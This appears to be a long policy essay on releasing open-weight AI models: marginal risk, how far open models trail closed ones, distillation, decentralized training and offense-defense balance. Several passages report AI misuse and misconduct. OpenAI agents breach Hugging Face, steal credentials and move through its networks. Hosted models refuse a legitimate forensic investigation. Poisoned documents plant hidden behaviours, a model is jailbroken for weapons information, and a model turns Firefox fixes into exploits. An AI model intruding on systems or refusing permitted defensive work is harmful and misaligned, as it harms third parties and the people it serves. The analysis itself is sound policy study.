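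The two sides therefore agreed on more than the publicity suggested. Amodei accepted that open weights widen access, strengthen at least some competition and give customers more control. He rejected the ideas that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite at least as likely in both cases.

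### Who decides what is dangerous

Staged release requires somebody to judge which capabilities are dangerous, and so far this has mostly been the companies that sell them. These companies decide which customers get the full version, and they gain if nobody else may publish a competing one. Opponents of enforcement object to imposing such judgements on people who had no part in making them. The letter's signers add that a few closed models create single points of failure. James "Spider" Marks, a retired general, similarly argued in a Fortune commentary (2026) that broader access to responsibly built models reduces the risk of concentrated control.

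Some people object on grounds of ownership. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, a blog essay, points out that users can truly own only the models they download. The essay suggests that if AI becomes central to economic life, open weights could decide whether people live as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs".

The June order against Anthropic lends this worry some support. The European Union's cybersecurity agency lost access to Mythos because of a decision in Washington, and no government could have withdrawn a downloaded model in the same way. Chinese policy raises a similar concern. The Indian Express' *China’s AI export order is a switch, not a wall* notes that Beijing's draft controls cover the transfer of weights but not access to a hosted service. Foreign customers could keep using the service but would remain dependent on a Chinese provider. In October, Vivek Chilukuri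 of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examined the consequences for countries that want control over their own AI. His paper, *A Closing Door on Open Weights?*, treats the draft as a possible shift in Beijing's long support for open models.

Enforcement could also fall hardest on people with the least influence. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Publication Norms for Responsible AI* (2020) came out of two workshops held with the Partnership on AI. The institute favoured release norms, and its six recommendations included statements of a paper's wider impact and stricter requirements for riskier research. But it warned that such norms could suppress marginalised researchers and drive work underground. To help detect discrimination, it suggested recording which papers were rejected as too risky, along with their authors' affiliations and possibly their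 demographics.

Developers who work in secret to avoid penalties would also be harder to persuade. If Connor Leahy had risked a fine or a closed account for publishing his copy of GPT-2, he would have had a good reason to say nothing until the file was online.

The best reply is that publishing is also an exercise of power. The Montreal institute complained that a small, privileged group takes risks on behalf of millions of people whom it rarely consults. That complaint applies to a programmer who uploads a dangerous model because they think everyone else is too timid, as well as to a laboratory. The people it might harm have no more say in the programmer's decision than in the laboratory's.

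Open weights don't remove dependence on large suppliers either. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warns that adopting Chinese open models uncritically would replace one dependency with another. Users can keep running a model they have downloaded, but they still need someone else to train its successor.

Public bodies could make the decision instead of the companies. Amodei's mandatory tests might have this effect if governments or independent evaluators ran them. This would satisfy people who mainly distrust commercial motives, but not those who also distrust the state, and the June order was a government's decision.

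### What outsiders can find

The letter's signers compare open weights with open-source software, which many people can inspect and repair. The Montreal institute notes that cryptographers likewise publish their systems so that as many people as possible can look for weaknesses. On this view, independent developers who take models apart do safety work that the original developer might never do, or might not want to publish.

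Tests of Chinese models offer some support. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* cites a 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek by a US government centre. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as American models, even when the testers used weights downloaded from Hugging Face. Having the weights let the testers show that the bias was in the model itself, not only in a filter on DeepSeek's servers. That year, the security firm CrowdStrike also found that DeepSeek-R1 was up to 50% more likely to write code with severe security flaws when a request mentioned politically sensitive subjects such as Tibet.

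But finding faults makes open-source software safer only if users install the repaired version. Most users of a widely used program do, because they want the protection. An attacker who has a model with weak safeguards wants to keep it, and the developer can't recall it, even after publishing a better version.

The security company Mindgard got Moonshot's Kimi 2.6 to produce dangerous information about weapons and attacks. Mindgard told Moonshot about the problem but had received no answer when CBS News reported the case.

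Weights are also much harder to inspect than code. The Manhattan Institute cites research showing that as few as 250 poisoned training documents can plant a hidden behaviour in a language model. It thinks checking a downloaded model for such behaviour is difficult and perhaps impossible. Researchers therefore learn about a model mostly by experimenting on it, and many experiments don't require a public release.

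A developer could give vetted researchers deeper access to a model on its own servers, including the ability to examine its internal workings and train modified versions. The review board that Liang and colleagues proposed could help choose the researchers. Such access would preserve much of the benefit of scrutiny while keeping the weights private.

Opponents can answer that controlled access lets a company choose its critics. OpenAI reviewed its partners' GPT-2 manuscripts before publication, and a developer with no affiliation might not even become a partner. An outside board with the power to grant access would solve much of this problem. The board that Liang and colleagues propose could only advise, so a company could still turn away a researcher it found inconvenient.

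### Hugging Face's investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and moved through several internal networks over a weekend. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker, far too many for its staff to read quickly, so it turned to leading hosted models to help work out what had happened.

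The models' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained large numbers of real attack commands. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and ran it on its own machines, so the stolen credentials listed in the log never left its systems. The analysis took hours rather than the usual days.

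The agents ran on a combination of models, including one OpenAI had not yet released. OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had already begun investigating with open models by the time the two companies made contact. This is a strong example for opponents of enforcement, because a withheld model did the damage from inside an established institution and a published model helped to repair it.

Hugging Face drew the narrower lesson that, before an attack begins, defenders should choose and test a capable model they can run themselves. It wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models".

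The case doesn't show that independents should be free to publish anything. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, which a company had already released, so a rule that delayed only stronger new models would have left it available. Providers could also approve security teams in advance and relax the filters for them. That would have prevented the refusals, but the investigators would still have had to send stolen credentials to another company. Small organisations might find it hard to get approval, though many would also struggle to run a large model themselves.

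Amodei's main counterexample is biology. A sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn widely available materials into a pandemic virus, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case. Giving everyone the same model would not give defenders time to make a vaccine. The argument that wide access helps defenders is much stronger for software than for disease, because a hospital's security team can start using a model the same afternoon they download it.

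### Marginal risk

Dangerous advice from a model doesn't make people more dangerous if they could have found the same advice in a library. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) that policymakers should therefore look at marginal risk, the risk an open model adds to that already posed by closed models and older technology.

The framework proposed by Kapoor and colleagues has six steps. An analyst specifies the threat, estimates the risk that already exists, and considers the defences already in place. The analyst then looks for evidence of marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add, asks how easily society could defend against it, and states the assumptions behind the answer. When Kapoor and colleagues reviewed earlier studies of misuse, they found the evidence too thin to establish the marginal risk in most areas.

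The method can also support restriction. In two worked examples, the authors judged the marginal risk to be low for automated discovery of software flaws but considerable for fake intimate images. The judgement about software flaws concerned the models of the time, and the analysis would have to be repeated for the far more capable models of 2026.

The case against binding independent developers is strongest for ordinary derivatives. Adapting a published model to summarise court judgments, for example, adds nothing that would help an attacker. The Manhattan Institute counts 151,448 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face. A reviewer who spent an hour on each and worked 2,000 hours a year would need about 76 years, nearly all of it spent on harmless models.

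Small additions can still accumulate, as with the suppliers who each published a model 5% more capable of harm than the last. Let R₀ be the risk before any release and Rᵢ the risk after release number i. The marginal risk of that release is Rᵢ − Rᵢ₋₁, and the sum over n releases is

(R₁ − R₀) + (R₂ − R₁) + … + (Rₙ − Rₙ₋₁) = Rₙ − R₀.

A rule that limits the harm each release adds doesn't limit the total harm. Regulators could avoid this by measuring every release against a fixed starting date, but the last developer might then have to withhold a nearly harmless model because others had used up the allowance.

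Marginal risk is also difficult to estimate because it depends on what other developers will do. Suppose two people have finished equivalent models, and the first one published would raise the risk by ten points while the second would add almost nothing. If each expects the other to publish, both can honestly estimate the marginal risk of their own release as near zero, and together they add ten points that neither feels responsible for. Their reasoning is sound if somebody really is about to publish an equivalent model, but if both would otherwise have waited, the expectation is self-fulfilling.

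CNAS's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) warns that a model that passes a badly designed test spreads worldwide, and anyone can then adapt it for harmful use. Part of the marginal risk of publishing weights is therefore the chance of discovering a danger too late to withdraw them.

### Antitrust protection in return for open releases

The leading AI laboratories want Congress to protect them from antitrust law when they cooperate against security threats, including theft and distillation of their models. The Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposes requiring laboratories that accept this protection to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after each model has passed an independent risk evaluation.

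The institute's main concern is competition with China. It reports that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. Brookings similarly describes policies that obstruct American open-weight developers as the greatest potential threat to the country's lead in AI. Competition with China is a reason to want more American open-weight models, but it has little bearing on whether an individual should be free to publish a dangerous derivative of one.

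Still, the trade would help independent developers. They would get tested parent models and know when to expect them. That date would give staged release something like the deadline that makes waiting tolerable in software security, since a developer who knows that the weights are coming in March has less reason to publish an imitation in January.

The institute admits that the range of suitable models may be narrow, since each must be good enough to compete with Chinese models, safe enough to publish and of little use to people trying to copy a laboratory's best work. A fixed schedule would also pressure evaluators to pass a model that was nearly safe enough. People who fear concentrated power may dislike a law that lets the largest laboratories cooperate more closely, even if the public gets some model weights in return.

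### Facts and values

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observes that the effects of open models are often ambiguous or hard to measure, so people tend to fall back on the risks or benefits they already care about most. This makes the dispute look more like a clash of values than it is. It is also about facts, including whether outsiders find faults that vetted researchers miss, whether defenders gain more than attackers, and how much a release adds to existing risk. The answers will differ between software and biology.

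Evidence can't settle how much safety someone should give up to own a model outright, or whether dependence on a company is a harm even when the company behaves well. Suppose tests showed that a model would let a few people start a pandemic. Anyone who had opposed restrictions only because the marginal risk was low would have to support withholding the model, but someone who believed in an unconditional right to own and share models would not. Few of the arguments for open weights rely on such a right.

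People also disagree about what to do while the evidence is missing. The letter's signers want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants tests before release. Regulators can learn from early cases of a common harm such as fraud and tighten the rules, but the first demonstration that a model can help cause a pandemic could be the pandemic itself. The choice especially affects independent developers because few can afford thorough tests. If they must prove that a model is safe, most will be unable to publish a capable one, but if somebody else must prove that it is dangerous, most models will be online before anyone has tried to do so.

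## How quickly outsiders reach a withheld capability

The case for withholding a model depends on how soon someone else would build the same thing, regardless of who has to prove that the model is safe or dangerous. If only five companies could reproduce a capability within two years, an informal agreement among them would hold it back that long. Persuading most developers would achieve little if several thousand people could reproduce it within months, because any one of the others could still release it, a problem known as the unilateralist's curse.

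An outsider can reach a withheld capability by training a model from scratch, imitating the answers of a hosted model, modifying weights that a supplier has published, or rediscovering a finding that somebody kept back. These routes take anything from many millions of dollars to a few evenings' work, so no single figure for "the lag" can cover all four. The most quoted figures measure only how far companies that publish weights trail companies that don't. They are still the place to start, because nobody can modify a model's weights until a supplier has published them.

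### How far open models trail closed ones

The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed ones on average. It compared them on its Capabilities Index, which combines many standard tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the highest-scoring open model and looked for the most recent date on which the leading model of the time was not clearly better than that model.

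Epoch recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the test results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. By that test, the average lag was four months. When the researchers required the open model's own score to be higher, the average lag was six months. A similar estimate for January 2023 to October 2025 had given three months, so the gap had widened slightly.

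Both figures may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, whose questions their developers can't practise on. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch's four-month gap would then be nearly eight months. But people who run private tests often use open models through outside hosting companies, and a badly configured host could make the models look worse than they are.

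Laboratories also don't release everything they have. Anthropic delayed wider access to Mythos by four months, and a lag counted from the release date leaves out the time when only Anthropic could use the model.

Another problem with using these figures to predict how long a withheld capability will stay out of reach is that they measure how old a closed model today's best open one can match. A developer deciding whether to withhold a new model wants to know how long others will take to match it. The two periods are the same only if progress is steady. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 matched a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. On the same index, GLM-5.2 scored 51 and Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 60. We can't tell from the 3.4-month lag when an open model will reach 60.

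### Hacking ability

In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cybersecurity, the capability that laboratories most often withheld that year. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short security tasks, which ranged in difficulty from manageable for a data analyst to requiring an expert. It found that GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and that DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

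The testers also let models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such networks. The networks were also undefended, which makes them easier targets than well-defended real ones. Together, the tests give a lag of four to seven months, down from the six to ten months AISI measured for models released between January and September 2025.

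Other measurements fall in or near the same range. Epoch AI's research list, *Open-weight models*, includes an October 2026 estimate of a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. Lyptus Research found a lag of about 5.7 months on 291 tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months*. Lyptus also found that the length of task the leading models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could handle tasks about half as long as closed ones.

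Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combined about fifteen security tests and put Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend. If open models kept to the earlier trend with a lag of six or seven months, they would match Mythos Preview 13 or 14 months after it appeared, in May or June 2027. This is a rough projection. AISI warns that its measurements can't predict whether open models will repeat the jump, and open models could match Mythos Preview sooner if it was the start of a faster trend.

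A rival laboratory reached the withheld capability within weeks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 came out the same month and became the second model to finish one of AISI's simulated attacks, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI offered it as a service, so a second established institution had the capability, but outsiders could not download the model.

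Open-weight models remained further behind. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but well behind the strongest closed American models. The two institutes then tested Kimi K3 together. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the model beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models on a test built from 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine.

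The outsiders described so far are a handful of companies with offices and investors, so a norm among suppliers could plausibly cover them. Once one of those companies publishes its weights, the number of other people who gain the capability depends largely on what it takes to run the model.

### From published weights to a home computer

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that models running on a single gaming graphics card, costing under $2,500, could match the leading models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The researchers calculated that the largest model that would fit in the card's memory had about 40 billion parameters, with each parameter compressed to roughly four bits. They drew one trend line through the best scores of models that fit and another through the best scores of any model, then measured the average lag between the lines. It was 6 to 8 months on three of the four measures and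 12 months on the fourth, in which people vote for the better of two answers.

The estimate is weaker evidence of what amateurs can do than it first appears. Epoch pointed out that small models are more likely to have been tuned for particular tests. The calculation also allowed only about 8,000 tokens of working text, or some 6,000 words. Longer text takes up memory that would otherwise hold the model. At 20,000 tokens, which some reasoning models already used for an average answer, Epoch's figures imply a limit of about 25 billion parameters instead of 40 billion. Breaking into a network takes far more text than that, so a model that fits on the card and matches an older leading model on exam questions may not match it at hacking.

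Kimi K3 is much too large for such a card. Its 1.4 terabytes of weights would fill 44 cards with 32 gigabytes each, which would cost around $110,000. Most individuals could not afford that, but a company or a well-funded group could.

A model's large size doesn't rule out use, because people can rent the hardware. Three servers with eight H100 chips each would have enough memory, and at $2 per chip per hour they would cost $48 an hour, or about $2,300 for a weekend. Paying a hosting company per request is cheaper. AISI estimated that a full attempt at its simulated network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro at the developers' advertised prices, against about $85 with the closed models it used for comparison. Thousands of people can afford that. But anyone who rents depends on a company that could refuse them, so the model's size puts an intermediary back between the published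 weights and most of the people who might want them.

Modifying the weights adds little delay. The adaptation worked through earlier takes the equivalent of two days on one H100. Most such changes redirect abilities the parent model already has. Restoring knowledge that a supplier filtered out takes longer because someone has to find suitable data first. For other capabilities, an independent developer trails the laboratories by a few days or weeks more than the most capable supplier does.

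### Imitating a hosted model

A developer who can't download a model can still distil it by training another model on its answers. Distillation is very cheap on a small scale.

In early 2025 researchers at Stanford and elsewhere collected 1,000 questions, along with answers and step-by-step reasoning from one of Google's hosted models. They used this data to fine-tune an open model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, producing s1-32B. Training took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about seven chip-hours. In Epoch AI's data, s1-32B scored 59.6% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, compared with 47% for the ordinary Qwen2.5 model of that size and 75% for OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024. s1-32B therefore closed a little under half of the gap to o1, although the scores come from different testers and may not be strictly comparable.

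The starting model matters as much as the answers. Qwen2.5 had already learned most of the science and mathematics during its original training, and the 1,000 examples mainly taught it to use that knowledge at greater length. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues found that imitations of ChatGPT picked up its confident style and that human raters liked them. But on tasks the copied answers didn't cover, the imitations closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT.

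Filters on a hosted model limit how much an imitator can learn about a withheld ability. If they stop the model from writing attacks, it produces no examples to copy, however many questions the imitator asks. Kimi K3 may be an example. The Decoder suggests that distillation could explain why it trails on exploits, and a model that learned partly from a filtered one would be expected to have this weakness. But Moonshot denies that distillation accounts for K3's performance, and it may have trained the model less on security.

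How hard it is to imitate a model by training on its answers also depends on the hosting company's safeguards. A person who needs 1,000 answers looks like any other customer, while a company that wants millions has to spread its requests across many accounts. Hosting companies can therefore expect to detect large-scale copying more often than the small jobs an independent developer would run. Small jobs are enough to teach a model a style of reasoning, but probably not a whole field of expertise.

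### Training from scratch

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), by Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown, gives the standard account of how capabilities spread. Chips get cheaper for the same amount of computation, and researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less computation. The cost of a given capability therefore falls, and more people can afford it. Pilz, Heim and Brown call this the access effect.

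The same improvements also let a company with a large budget build something better than before, which is called the performance effect. Large developers can therefore keep their advantage by moving on to new capabilities while today's become cheap enough for small developers to reach. In this account, large developers usually discover a dangerous ability first and can warn others, which gives them time to prepare before the ability eventually reaches everyone.

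A simple formula gives the delay. If a capability costs C to train today and the cost falls by a factor of r each year, someone with a budget of B can afford it after

t = ln(C/B) / ln(r) years.

The Brown students' copy of GPT-2 cost about $50,000 in computing time. For a developer with that budget to repeat a $100 million training run, the price would have to fall 2,000-fold. That would take 6.9 years if the price fell three-fold a year, and 4.2 years if it fell six-fold a year.

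A starting point of $100 million may be too high for a recent open model. Epoch estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026. At the speed assumed in the earlier H100 example and $2 per chip per hour, the final run would cost about $9 million, excluding salaries and failed experiments. The table gives the wait from both starting points.

| Yearly fall in cost | Years from $100 million to $50,000 | Years from $9 million to $50,000 |
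|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold | 14.3 | 9.8 |
| 3-fold | 6.9 | 4.7 |
| 6-fold | 4.2 | 2.9 |
| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.3 |

Published estimates of how fast better methods reduce the computation needed for a given capability range from 1.7-fold to about four-fold a year. Hernandez and Brown of OpenAI found in 2020 that the computation needed to train an image classifier to a fixed standard had halved every 16 months, or fallen 1.7-fold a year. For language models, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that it halves about every eight months (95% confidence interval 5 to 14), or falls 2.8-fold a year (1.8 to 5.3). In January 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that the gain from better methods had reached about four-fold a year. Cheaper chips also increase the computation a dollar buys by perhaps 30 to 40% a year.

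The highest figures measure the price of using a model rather than the cost of training one. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of reaching a given test score had fallen five- to ten-fold a year. Competition between sellers lowers this price, as do better hardware and methods. The figure helps predict how many people can afford to run a capable model, but is less useful for predicting who can train one.

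Independent developers may also benefit less from algorithmic progress than the averages suggest. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and colleagues found that the most important improvements saved far more computation in large training runs than in small ones, and that progress for small models had been much slower than people assumed. A developer with $50,000 can train only a small model. Laboratories have also stopped publishing many of their methods, so outsiders may not know about some improvements.

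GPT-2 offers a rough check on the two rates in the main example. In July 2024 the researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of its full size in a day on one rented server for $672. The students' figure five years earlier was $50,000, so the cost fell about 2.4-fold a year, which is slower than either rate.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's index in January 2026, five months after GPT-5 scored 150. Epoch's estimates imply that Moonshot used about an eleventh as much computation as GPT-5 required, though Epoch calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative. Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much the company learned from other models' outputs. Still, a follower can sometimes nearly match the leader with far less computation, presumably because it already knows that the result is possible.

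Even at the faster rates, a lone developer training from scratch would be several years behind the leaders. During those years, few people could break a norm of withholding by training their own model, and most of them work for institutions.

### Pooling volunteers' machines

Independent developers could shorten the wait by combining their hardware, but the main obstacle is the slow connection between their machines. Chips in a data centre exchange results after every training step over links thousands of times faster than a home connection. Epoch calculated that training a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 this way over ordinary home connections would take about 5,000 years.

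Researchers have found ways to send much less data. In one method, each group of machines trains its own copy of the model for up to several hundred steps before comparing results with the others. The groups can also round off the numbers they exchange or send only the largest changes. These methods make training somewhat less effective, especially as the number of groups grows. Epoch estimates that a run with 10,000 groups might need six times as much computation as a run in a data centre to reach the same result.

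Two training runs in 2026 let people join without individual approval. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) describe one of them in *Covenant-72B* and call it the largest of its kind. It trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, which took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual rule of thumb. The model scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, slightly above Meta's Llama 2 of similar size, which came out in July 2023. On this loose comparison, the collaboration had caught up with an open model almost three years old.

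The participants had more computing power than hobbyists usually do. Organisers expected each to bring at least eight B200s, Nvidia chips that are more than twice as fast as an H100 and are normally used in data centres. Turnout was lower than expected for a time, and the organisers had to lengthen the training schedule.

Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, report a run that came closer to the ideal of volunteers training a model at home. Over 40 days, 330 machines, mostly with consumer graphics cards, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times without stopping the run, and the network was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s. Each machine held only one section of the model, so none needed enough memory for all of it. But the run used about 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, less than 1/200 of Epoch's estimate for Kimi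 K2.5.

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that the largest decentralized training runs at the time had used about a thousandth of the computation used to train leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. The computation used in these runs had been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with five-fold for leading models. If both trends continued, decentralized runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

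Epoch AI doubted that projects training models on pooled computers would catch up with the leading laboratories this decade, because they depend on other people to supply the machines. The biggest volunteer computing project, Folding@home, simulates proteins for medical research. At its peak it had enough power for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days, twice the EU's threshold for systemic risk and more than three times the estimate for Kimi K2.5. The equipment behind Bitcoin cost about $30 billion, and the same money could pay for a run about 150 times larger than Folding@home's. But people joined Folding@home during a pandemic, and Bitcoin pays its participants. A project to train a model that laboratories considered too dangerous to release might attract fewer or different volunteers.

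These projects weaken the plan to enforce rules through cloud providers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) attributes the plan's appeal to the fact that large data centres are easy to detect and have few owners. A run spread over hundreds of homes involves no cloud provider. Even if participants rented their chips, each would look like a small customer, far below the reporting thresholds that Heim and colleagues had in mind. MIRI's proposed limit of 16 H100s would only just cover a Covenant participant, whose eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s, and would not cover someone with a gaming card.

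Other intermediaries remain, however. Covenant's participants exchanged their results through storage run by Cloudflare, a large American internet company. Pluralis Research, which organised the home-computer run, operated the services that admitted new machines and saved copies of the model. An official who wanted to stop either run could have contacted a company involved in it, at least until the organisers found substitutes.

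Nobody could have recalled the model, though, because Covenant's organisers published both its final weights and versions from partway through training under a licence that allows almost any use. With a more dangerous model, that practice would put early versions online before anyone could test the finished one.

### Rediscovering a finding

Someone can make the same discovery as a withheld finding without copying a model or even knowing that anyone has withheld it. The delay from withholding lasts until one other person makes the discovery and decides to publish or use it.

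Security researchers have measured how often different people independently find the same software flaw. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 flaws that a private group had kept secret, and estimated that other people found and disclosed about 5.7% of them within a year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 4,000 flaws reported to software makers, and found that two or more people independently discovered 15 to 20% of them within a year. The secret flaws may have been harder to find, which would explain part of the difference. At these rates, if a laboratory kept quiet about 1,000 flaws, outsiders would find between 57 and 200 of them in the first year.

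In both studies, people searched for flaws without today's models. When one laboratory's model finds a flaw in an afternoon, other models of similar ability are likely to find many of the same flaws, and according to the measurements above, such models become downloadable within months. The old rates are therefore probably too low, but no comparable study shows by how much.

Security fixes can also reveal the flaws they repair, so outsiders don't have to find them on their own. In October 2026 Epoch researchers had GLM-5.3 study Firefox security fixes that were already public in the browser's source code but had not yet reached users. According to the summary in Epoch's list, the model turned fixes into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The model's weights are open, and many independent developers could afford that price.

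Methods for building models spread in a similar way. In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. OpenAI hid most of the reasoning and didn't publish the training method. Four months later DeepSeek published R1, a model of similar ability, with its weights and an explanation of its training. Within days a graduate student at Berkeley reproduced the basic effect in a small model, on a number puzzle, for about $30. A well-funded company had needed months to work out the method, but once DeepSeek described it, almost anyone with some programming skill could try it.

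That company was an established institution, as were the ones that caught up with leading hacking abilities in 2026. Nobody can say how often independents made similar discoveries that year, because an outsider can't show that they have matched a result the laboratory never described, and someone who rediscovers a dangerous one may keep quiet or sell it. The dated receipts that physicists used in 1940 could help. If laboratories and independents both registered digital fingerprints of the findings they withheld, they could compare dates once the findings became public and learn how long such secrets usually last.

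## Whether delay helps defenders more than attackers

In mid-2026, open-weight models trailed the best closed ones at hacking by four to seven months. A software company can fix many flaws in that time, while a hospital may still be choosing a supplier for new equipment. A staged-release norm can be worth keeping if defenders use the delay well, even though some independent developer will eventually break it. Otherwise, everyone could obey the norm for years and its only effect on defenders would be to keep a useful tool from them.

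### What decides who gains

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) lists the factors that decide whether publishing research helps attackers or defenders more. The paper followed the dispute over GPT-2, in which both sides borrowed arguments from computer security. Aaron Gokaslan, one of the Brown students who published a copy of the model, told Shevlane and Dafoe that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, and he criticised OpenAI's much longer delay on that basis. Shevlane and Dafoe doubted the comparison because software flaws are unusually easy to fix.

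| Factor | Publication looks better when | Publication looks worse when |
|---|---|---|
| Other ways to get the knowledge | Attackers have it already or would soon find it | Only people who wouldn't misuse it could have found it |
| Ability to use it | Attackers would still need scarce skills or equipment | The publication contains nearly everything they need |
| People looking for a defence | Many more start work once they know of the problem | Few can help, or they already knew |
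| Existence of a defence | A small change removes the weakness | The weakness is part of how the system works |
| Spreading the defence | One company can update everybody | Millions of people must each act or pay |

Most software flaws fall in the middle column. The maker can often write a fix within weeks and send it out automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in master-key locks that a researcher published in 2003. Anyone with the key to one room could work out the master key to the whole building, and the only complete remedy was to give up master keys. Harm from research on dangerous viruses can be even harder to remedy, since some viruses, such as HIV, have no vaccine despite decades of work.

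"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" (2020) concluded that openness probably has weaker security benefits in AI than in computer security. That conclusion was about AI in general, and it applies less well to models that find software flaws, because developers can fix the flaws these models find.

Attackers also differ in how much they gain. The most capable can make the discovery themselves, and the least capable can't use a technical paper. Shevlane and Dafoe place those who gain most in a "Goldilocks zone" between the two. Who falls in that zone depends on the form of the release. A paper helps people who can program, while a finished tool with a simple interface helps people who can't.

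Developers often excuse a release by saying that someone else would soon have published the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe would have researchers set this aside and ask what they would want the whole field to do. This is a good way to choose a norm because it stops developers from using each other as an excuse, but it doesn't reliably predict what one developer's restraint will achieve. If someone else publishes a week later, waiting gives defenders only that extra week.

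### Delay as time to adapt

In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse*, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued that governments can't keep a capability scarce for long without increasingly intrusive controls, because the cost of reaching it keeps falling. But they do have some time between its first appearance at a leading laboratory and its wide availability. Toner called this period an "adaptation buffer" and wanted governments to use it to make society harder to harm.

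On this view, a norm of staged release can succeed even if somebody eventually breaks it. A hacking model does much less damage if an independent developer publishes it after hospitals have repaired the flaws it can find. The norm is also easier to accept because developers have to wait only until a particular piece of work is done.

But somebody has to do that work, and a delay doesn't give anyone a reason to start. Some defences, such as vaccines, may also take longer than the buffer lasts, so people who mainly fear pandemics have reason to want stricter limits than Toner does.

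### Whose access a restriction delays

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, turns these considerations into a mathematical model. A laboratory has finished a dual-use AI model, and Commey compares four policies by their total effect on society:

- Controlled access: people use the model through a service or another gated arrangement.
- Defender-first window: selected defenders get the model at once, and everyone else gets the weights on a later date.
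- Safeguarded open weights: the laboratory publishes the weights immediately, with default protections against misuse.
- Minimally restricted open weights: the laboratory publishes them immediately with few protections.

When a release is delayed, sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute by stealing weights, distilling a hosted model or using a foreign one. Opportunistic attackers have few such options and mostly use what is easy to get. Defenders are scattered organisations and software maintainers, many with little money.

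In Commey's model, adversaries under a restriction find an adequate substitute at a constant rate s, and defenders do so at a constant rate d. The average wait is one divided by the rate. The starting values are s = 0.95 a year and d = 0.70 a year, so the average wait is about 12.6 months for adversaries and 17 months for defenders. The rates for separate routes to a substitute add together. For example, if theft had a rate of 0.50 and rival releases had a rate of 0.45, the total would be 0.95.

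The model then adds up how long each group can expect to have the capability, giving later years less weight. With a discount rate r, a group whose substitution rate is λ has

A = λ / (r(λ + r))

discounted years of access. Commey uses r = 0.35, which gives adversaries 2.09 years and defenders 1.90. The restriction therefore leaves adversaries ahead by 0.18 of a year, or about two months. A rises with λ, so adversaries have the advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

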